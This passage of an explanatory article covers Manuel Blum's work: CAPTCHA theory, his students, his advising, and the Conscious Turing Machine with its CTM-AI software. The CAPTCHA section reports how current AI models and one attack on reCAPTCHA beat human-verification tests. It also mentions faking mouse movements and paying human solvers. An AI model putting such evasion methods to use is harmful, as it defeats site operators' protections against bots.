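Suppose someone has a program that nearly always passes. Given a distorted picture from a known collection of N pictures, they can pair it with each original in turn and choose at random among the pairs the program accepts. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that this finds the right original with a probability of at least η/(1 + 2N(1 − η)), where η is the program's pass rate. For 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99.9 per cent of the time, that is about one in three, compared with one in 1,000 for a blind guess. A program that passes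 half the time yields nothing useful, as expected, because a program can pass that often by always answering "yes".

The "public" in the name also refers to a rule from cryptography that the test's code must be open, with only the random choices in each round kept secret. A test that drew its questions from a secret book might keep bots out for years, but anyone who obtained the book could beat it without advancing AI.

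The paper acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Someone who fears that an adversary can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048 bits, but AI problems have no similar parameter to increase. The nearest substitute is repetition. If the best program passes 10 per cent of the time, it passes two tests in a row only 1 per cent of the time. Repetition can widen any gap between people and programs, provided that people start ahead. CAPTCHAs also have an advantage over encryption, which often has to protect a message for decades. A CAPTCHA only has to work when someone takes it, so a program written next year cannot undo last year's tests.

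Many AI researchers expected programs to solve every hard AI problem eventually. Von Ahn and colleagues used this expectation to argue for CAPTCHAs, since breaking one would solve a useful AI problem and, until then, websites could use it to tell people from bots. They contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

One use they had in mind was hiding messages in pictures from a censor who distorts every image. The sender and receiver share a key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each picture. To send a 1, the sender picks a picture at random and sends it if its value is 1. Otherwise the sender picks a second picture at random and sends that, whatever its value. The pictures look like any others, but about three in four carry the right bit. A receiver with a program that recognises distorted pictures can recover the message by majority vote.

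In 2002, before the paper appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of Berkeley achieved the first break with a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80 per cent of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in text recognition.

### What is left of CAPTCHA

Distorted text no longer keeps programs out. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave ten kinds of CAPTCHA to eight AI models that could see and operate a web page. The five leading models read the distorted text 98 to 100 per cent of the time. *MCA-Bench* (2025) compared people with a small model trained for the task. The model read 98.5 per cent of distorted words and people read 84 per cent. On another style of character test, however, the model scored only 32 per cent and people scored 92 per cent.

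When programs outperform people on a test, repeating it increases their advantage. At those rates for distorted words, a site that required ten correct answers in a row would admit 86 per cent of bots and 17 per cent of people.

Picture tests have also weakened. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes an attack on reCAPTCHA, a later system that von Ahn helped to develop and Google now owns. The attack used free models on the attacker's own computer, with no extra training. It solved 58 per cent of the challenges with separate pictures and 43.5 per cent of those that cut one picture into a grid, but it passed 92.6 per cent of 500 live sessions. The session rate is presumably higher because a failed challenge leads to another one. Three independent tries at 58 per cent, for example, give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. Such retries undo the protection that repeating the test was meant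 to give.

Some newer tests are still hard for some models. In May 2025 people averaged 93.3 per cent on the 20 types of puzzle in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), well ahead of every model tested. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a strong general-purpose model, scored 47.8 per cent on the same puzzles and 7.2 per cent on a newer set called NextGen-CAPTCHAs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models trying to pick out the odd shape in a set and going over the same images until the challenge expired. In the same month, however, GPT-6 passed all 48 levels of a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码* (2026).

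Checking how a user solves the puzzle seems to work better than making the puzzle harder. When Song and colleagues also required a plausible record of clicks and drags, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 23.8 per cent, and the best model reached 45 per cent. But this protection differs from the one in the 2003 paper, because an attacker who knew the rules could perhaps break the test without solving any hard AI problem, by writing a program to fake the right movements.

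So the security claim holds only for particular puzzles and particular models, and probably not for long. The "either outcome" argument has fared better, since machines did learn to read distorted text and recognise objects, and both abilities are useful. CAPTCHA was only partly responsible for this progress. It prompted Mori and Malik's work, but the reCAPTCHA attack used general vision models that were not built to pass the test.

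The argument also leaves out a third outcome. Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, as 爱范儿 points out, and the bot then gets into the site without any advance in AI.

### The students and their work

Blum had supervised 26 doctoral students by 1995. Carnegie Mellon News reported more than 29 in 2002, and later biographies give 34 (USENIX) or 35 (Peking University, where he held a visiting chair). Three of his students have won the Turing Award, and more than 20 are professors in leading computer science departments, according to MIT Technology Review.

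Leonard Adleman shared the 2002 Turing Award with Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir for RSA, the encryption system that made factoring commercially important. He later used DNA to solve a small routing problem. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who had both worked on cryptography with Blum at Berkeley, shared the 2012 award. They defined what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing about its contents. They and Charles Rackoff also invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

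Others moved further from Blum's own subjects:

- Michael Sipser, with Merrick Furst and James Saxe, proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomially many gates to tell whether the number of 1s in their input is odd.
- Dana Angluin studied learners that can ask questions. She showed that such a learner can efficiently identify any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory.
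- Ronitt Rubinfeld went from program checking to algorithms that estimate the properties of a huge data set after reading only a tiny part of it.
- Mor Harchol-Balter works on queues. With Nikhil Bansal, she showed that computers can serve short jobs first with much less harm to long jobs than people had feared.
- Luis von Ahn built games with Blum in which players label pictures or supply common-sense facts, as Carnegie Mellon's page on Blum records. He then used reCAPTCHA to have people transcribe words from scanned books, and co-founded the language-learning company Duolingo.

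In 2025 Ryan Williams proved a new result about time and memory, the two resources with which complexity theory began. He showed that any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous general bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million, though the new computation may take vastly longer than the original.

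Williams's result ties memory to time far more tightly than the general bound in Blum's thesis. It implies that some problems solvable in memory proportional to the input length n need nearly n² steps on such a machine.

### How Blum advised

Former students told MIT Technology Review that Blum asked them questions and neither criticised their ideas nor told them what to work on. Harchol-Balter's field had little to do with his, and she said other professors would have sent her to somebody else. Lenore Blum said he made sure each student had a separate area to develop and never asked anyone to take the next step in someone else's work.

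Blum did steer his students, though less openly. Rubinfeld remembered that he always smiled but smiled wider when he liked an idea, and students worked to earn the wider smile. He also had a notoriously bad memory and had usually forgotten a dull idea by the next meeting.

Explaining things to Blum was the demanding part. Russell Impagliazzo, now a professor at the University of California, San Diego, thought for months that Blum was testing him, until he realised that Blum really wanted to understand. Students had to put their ideas in concrete terms, and Impagliazzo considers this the most valuable skill they learned. Williams said that Blum expected to learn something at every weekly meeting, so students had to know their work thoroughly.

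Dana Mackenzie, who met Blum at the 2013 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, heard a similar story from Eric Chung, who had taken Blum's algorithms course at Berkeley. Chung missed a test and went to Blum's office to take it orally. Blum asked to see Chung's hardware laboratory instead, questioned him at length about his work, and gave him an A.

Blum's written *Advice to a Beginning Graduate Student* is more directive. He urged students to write while they think, arguing that a Turing machine is far more powerful than a finite automaton only because it has something to write on.

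It is harder to say how much the method contributed to the students' success. Blum credits their talent and says only that he enjoys their ideas more than most advisers do. The testimony comes from people who did well, and there is none from students who struggled without firmer direction. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon also attract some of the world's strongest applicants, many of whom sought out Blum. His early students also benefited from entering a young field with many important questions still open.

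The best reply is the variety of the students' subjects. An adviser who simply recruited talented people to his own research programme would have produced more specialists in complexity and cryptography, and fewer in queues or language teaching. The variety is good evidence that Blum gave his students freedom, but weaker evidence that freedom made them successful, because able students with an inattentive adviser would also have chosen varied subjects. A fair test would compare them with equally promising students who had other advisers in the same departments. Harchol-Balter attributes her confidence to six years of his encouragement, but nobody can know how she would have fared with an adviser who worked on queues.

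## The Conscious Turing Machine, with Lenore Blum

McCulloch and Pitts had steered Blum away from studying consciousness at MIT, and he did not publish a theory of it until about sixty years later. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021) defined the Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), a formal model of consciousness. Manuel and Lenore Blum had released a first version in 2020, when Manuel was 82, and they also taught the material at Carnegie Mellon and Peking University.

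Two more papers followed. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) applied the machine to dreams, free will and several oddities of vision. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) made the boldest claim of the three. The Blums have since revised that paper and regard it as an extended outline of a monograph with their son Avrim, which they date to 2026.

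### A theatre without a director

The model starts from global workspace theory, which the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars compares the mind to a theatre in which a few actors perform on a stage before a huge audience of specialised unconscious processes. Information becomes conscious when it reaches the stage and becomes available to the whole audience at once. The theory grew out of earlier research on thinking and problem-solving, much of it by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon.

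The Blums replaced the metaphor with definitions. Their audience consists of 2²⁴ processors, or about 16.8 million, a number they chose to match very roughly the ten million or so columns of cells in the human cortex. The stage holds a single message, which they call a chunk. The machine works in ticks of a clock:

1. At every tick, each processor submits a chunk. It contains a short piece of information (the gist), the processor's address, the time, and a positive or negative number. The size of the number shows how important the processor considers the gist, and the sign shows whether the news is good or bad.
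2. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, for 24 rounds of one tick each.
3. The winner reaches the stage, and one tick later every processor receives it.
4. The processors work on what they have received and submit new chunks in response.

A new tournament begins at every tick, so a winner also arrives at every tick once the first tournament has finished. At ten ticks a second, a chunk takes 2.4 seconds to reach the stage. Matches between eight chunks instead of two would cut this to 0.8 seconds, which the Blums consider closer to the brain's speed.

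Baars's theatre also has a stage manager, or central executive. The Blums removed it because a manager would have to know in advance which processors could help with a problem. Their example is a guest at a party who cannot remember a woman's name. One processor gets the question onto the stage. Another supplies the memory that the two met in a neuroscience class, and a third supplies a wrong guess, that the name begins with S. An hour later, on the drive home, a processor produces the name "Tina", without any manager having to know where it was stored.

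The processors also learn from the episode. The one that suggested S lowers the importance it gives its own chunks, and the one that was right raises it. In the 2021 version, the first multiplies that importance by 1/2 and the second by 3/2.

Processors can also form direct links, which bypass the stage. When a machine is first learning to ride a bicycle, it has to send nearly everything through the stage. Once the relevant processors are linked, it can ride without conscious attention until something gets in the way.

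### Who gets the stage

Suppose only four processors compete, with chunks of strength 4, 1, 2 and 3. (Strength is the size of the number, whatever its sign.) The first round pairs 4 with 1, and 2 with 3. A coin toss weighted by strength decides each match, so the first chunk beats the second with probability 4/5. The winner enters the final with the pair's combined strength, 5. The other pair's total is also 5, so the first chunk, if it gets that far, wins the final with probability 5/10. Its chance of reaching the stage is therefore 4/5 × 5/10 = 0.4, which equals its share of the total strength.

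If the first chunk meets the chunk of strength 3 instead, its chance of winning the tournament is 4/7 × 7/10, again 0.4. The total that a chunk carries from one match cancels with the same number in the next, so the pairings don't affect its chance in a tournament of any size. Blum and Blum gave a similar four-chunk example and called the general proof self-evident.

An ordinary tournament lacks this property. If winners kept only their own strength, the first chunk would win about 49 per cent of the time when its first opponent was the weakest rival, and 41 per cent when it was the strongest. That would be a serious flaw in a brain or a machine whose processors cannot change positions.

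The Blums first tried a version without chance, in which the stronger chunk always wins, and found two problems. First, the winner could depend on the order of the chunks. With strengths of 3, 3, 1 and 4 and the same rule about totals, the first chunk wins, but if the second and third chunks are swapped, the fourth wins. Second, if two chunks had strengths of 1,024 and 1,025 and all the others were negligible, one of the two would stay on stage until the numbers changed. The random rule gives each of them about half the time.

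The tournament can also favour good or bad news. The Blums give the machine a "disposition" d between −1 and 1, and multiply a chunk's strength by 1 + d if its number is positive and by 1 − d if it is negative. With d at 0.5, good news is three times as likely to reach the stage as equally important bad news. At −1 only bad news gets through, and the Blums say the machine is hopelessly depressed and only a reboot can help it. They therefore predict that electric shock therapy should work as well for mania as for depression. Psychiatrists have used it for both for decades, so the prediction is a weak test of the model.

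Blum and Blum point out that a pseudo-random generator, of the kind Manuel Blum helped to invent at Berkeley, could replace truly random coin tosses. The machine would then be deterministic, yet they argue that it would still feel free. A machine choosing a chess move knows that it can work out the consequences of several moves and pick the best, but it does not know which move that will be until it has finished the calculation. They define free will as the ability to break the laws of physics, which nobody has, and attribute the feeling of it to limited time and computing power.

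### Attention and awareness

The Blums divide consciousness into conscious attention and conscious awareness. Conscious attention consists of all processors receiving a chunk at the same time. The Blums' first two papers called this conscious awareness, but they now use that term for the felt side of experience, such as the hurt of a pain or the look of red. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why any physical process should have a felt side.

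Their account of awareness depends on Brainish, the language in which the processors communicate. Each Brainish word points to an earlier chunk, which is the word's meaning. A processor's address and a time are enough to identify that chunk, because every processor stores every chunk that has ever reached the stage. A gist contains at most eight words, and a processor unpacks it by looking up the chunks they point to. This has to be fast, so the processors are machines that can jump to any place in memory rather than Turing machines, which would have to move along a tape one cell at a time.

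Blum and Blum use the example of a newborn machine that lacks oxygen to illustrate how the language begins. A gauge submits chunks with more and more negative numbers until one reaches the stage. Every processor then has to work on making the number less negative, but none has a method for doing so. The limbs flail and the voice cries out. Crying opens the lungs, and the gauge's reading recovers. A pointer to the gauge's chunk becomes the machine's first word for pain. When the machine skins its knee some years later, its word for that pain builds on the older ones.

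The machine also builds a model of the world, with sketches of outside objects and of its own body and thoughts, all labeled in Brainish. It labels its left leg SELF after repeatedly finding that the real leg moves when it moves the leg in the model. In time it may attach the labels SELF and CONSCIOUS to its sketch of itself.

The machine is consciously aware of a chunk if it pays attention to it and all the processors unpack it in the same tick. Two axioms connect these events with experience:

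1. When all processors receive a chunk simultaneously, this evokes a unitary experience in the machine.
2. When the machine unpacks a chunk, this evokes a unique subjective experience, which fuses the experiences evoked by the meanings of the words in it. The chunk's number determines how intense and how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is.

The Blums describe the second as a working axiom. Together the two imply their theorem that conscious awareness evokes a unique, unitary, subjective experience.

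The labels lead to a prediction about pain asymbolia, a condition in which people know that they are in pain but do not suffer from it. In the model, this can happen if the sketch of an injured knee has the label SELF but not PAIN, or PAIN but not SELF. Researchers had already proposed explanations similar to each of these. The Blums predict that both forms of the condition exist, and doctors could look for them in patients.

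### Why the Blums call machine consciousness inevitable

The Blums have four grounds for their claim:

- The model agrees at a high level with many of the major scientific theories of consciousness.
- It explains, also at a high level, many phenomena that people associate with consciousness.
- It gives some insight into how a machine could have subjective experience.
- Engineers could clearly build it.

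People with blindsight say that they cannot see, yet they can cross a cluttered room without bumping into things. In the Conscious Turing Machine, this happens if the vision processors cannot get their chunks onto the stage but still have links to the processor that controls walking. In another experiment, people counting the passes between basketball players in white shirts fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The machine would miss the gorilla too, because its vision processors would give very little importance to anything black. Viewers of a film can overlook large changes to a room between shots because the same short gist, such as "a mansion with a detective, a butler and a body", fits both versions.

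These explanations are simple and plausible, but most of them need only the competition and the broadcast, so they support global workspace theory at least as much as they support the Blums' additions to it. They also concern what people notice and report, which a machine could reproduce whether or not it felt anything.

The machine's agreement with other theories of consciousness is less significant than it seems, because the Blums leave out the parts on which the theories conflict. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to the way a system's parts physically affect one another. The Blums expect their machine to score highly on the theory's measure because it has so much feedback and interconnection. But the theory's supporters deny that an ordinary computer acquires the relevant structure by running a program, so their judgment of the machine would depend on its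 physical hardware.

The fourth ground depends on the third, because engineers' ability to build the machine makes conscious machines likely only if the machine would be conscious.

The Blums do not present the CTM as a description of the brain or as the only possible conscious machine. They say that a simulation that alters the CTM's key internal structures and processes will not, in general, share its experience. A universal Turing machine could compute everything a CTM does, but it would deliver the broadcast to one processor after another. They say it would record the simultaneous reception without experiencing it.

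This position is unusual for a computer scientist and awkward for Blum's own field, which normally treats two machines as equivalent if they compute the same function. It also makes it harder to say what would count as building a CTM, since most AI programs run on hardware that shares a limited number of circuits among many tasks.

### Does the machine feel anything?

In 2022, Blum and Blum acknowledged that their formal definitions of awareness "do not prove that the CTM is conscious" in the usual sense. They argued only that the machine has the feeling that it is conscious. They asked readers to judge the definitions by how well they fit common intuitions and the findings of neuroscience.

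The axioms of 2024 do not close the gap. The second assumes what a sceptic doubts, that unpacking a chunk evokes an experience, and the theorem repeats it. Nobody can check this assumption. Blum also built the theory in his thesis on two axioms, but anyone can check that running time satisfies those.

In further reply, the Blums side with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, who hold that consciousness is a kind of illusion. On this view, feelings exist but are not what people take them to be, much as a film looks continuous although it consists of still pictures. If so, a theory of consciousness need only explain why a machine regards itself as conscious, and the CTM makes a reasonable start. Anyone who thinks pain is more than this will find that the model leaves it out.

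The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey object that consciousness requires a living organism. The Blums answer that it is a property of any properly organised computing system, whether its parts are flesh or silicon. Humphrey had written a chapter imagining how a primitive sea creature might have developed a sense of self. The Blums rewrote part of it with the CTM as the main character and sent it to him. He replied that it would be great if they could meld the theories.

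The exercise suggests that one can tell Humphrey's story without mentioning life, but it doesn't suggest that life is irrelevant. The CTM has gauges for fuel and temperature, and it acts to keep them in range, as an animal does. The two sides disagree about whether a low reading on such a gauge could amount to hunger.

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis considers what a model this simple can establish. She works on integrated information theory, so she is not a neutral judge, but she treats the CTM with some respect, as a true toy model that tries to identify the minimum needed for felt experience. Researchers can use such models to learn whether a theory is coherent and what it implies, but not to show that it is true, because they can test a theory only against their own consciousness and that of other people who can report what they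 experience.

She also thinks the Blums, in their 2021 paper, left the "feeling of consciousness" unspecified and had yet to work out Brainish. They have since defined Brainish in detail. Her first point still holds, because the second axiom specifies when a feeling occurs and how strong it is, but not what it consists of.

A handful of neurons can form a small workspace that broadcasts to its neighbours, and supporters of global workspace theory must either accept that such a toy model is slightly conscious or say what it lacks. Albantakis objects to answers, such as a minimum size, that serve only to avoid the embarrassment of calling it conscious. The Blums' 2024 definitions treat the number of processors as adjustable and set no minimum, so a CTM with four processors would seem to qualify as conscious, provided it had Brainish and a model of its world.

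### CTM-AI

In 2022 the Blums called the CTM a framework for understanding consciousness, not a blueprint for a conscious AI. Four years later they helped turn it into working software. *CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system whose processors are existing AI models and software tools. Haofei Yu and Yining Zhao of the University of Illinois led the work. Paul Liang of MIT, who had worked on a version of Brainish as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, also took part.

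To decide whether a speaker in a video clip is being sarcastic, for example, one processor analyzes the words, another the voice and a third the picture. Each writes a short finding in English, adds questions for the others, and scores itself on relevance, confidence and surprise, with surprise counting for a fifth of the total. The system picks one finding at random, with better odds for higher scores. If the chosen finding's score is high enough, that finding becomes the answer. Otherwise, all the processors receive it, and the processor that wrote it forms links with other high-scoring processors. Linked processors answer each other's questions, and another round begins. Fewer than ten processors are usually active, so the system does not use the tournament tree.

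Yu and colleagues tested it on sarcasm (MUStARD), humour (UR-FUNNY), using software tools (StableToolBench) and completing tasks on websites (WebArena-Lite). The table compares it with a single model and with the best of six other ways of combining several models. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model well behind the strongest of 2026. The first two rows give F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, and the others give the percentage of tasks completed.

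| Test | Single model | Best rival combination | CTM-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 71.7 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| Humour | 70.8 | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| Software tools | 32.9 | 58.3 | 62.9 |
| Websites | 12.1 | 20.7 | 25.1 |

The gains are large for tools and websites but tiny for sarcasm. With a different model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, accuracy on sarcasm rose from 54.8 to 66.8 per cent, but accuracy on humour fell from 70.2 to 66.6 per cent. The system is also slower on some tasks, taking about 43 seconds and 17 model calls for each humour clip, compared with 9 seconds and one call for the single model.

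The researchers also switched off parts of the system one at a time. On sarcasm, the F1 score fell by 6.7 points without repeated rounds, 5.6 without the competition, 3.9 without links and 3.5 without the broadcast. The parts evidently depend on one another. But each reduced version did worse than the single model, which processes the words, sound and picture together. Much of the workspace's effect here is therefore to compensate for dividing the input.

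None of this settles whether the system is conscious, and Yu and colleagues do not say that it is. The tests measure how well it turns inputs into answers, but the Blums hold that consciousness depends on what happens inside a system, not on that ability. By their standard, CTM-AI also lacks much of what awareness requires. Its processors communicate in English rather than in a language that has grown out of the system's own history, and its design includes no type of processor for modeling the system itself. Yu and colleagues write that the system "becomes consciously aware" of a finding when all the processors receive it. The Blums used the term this way in 2022, but they now consider this only attention.
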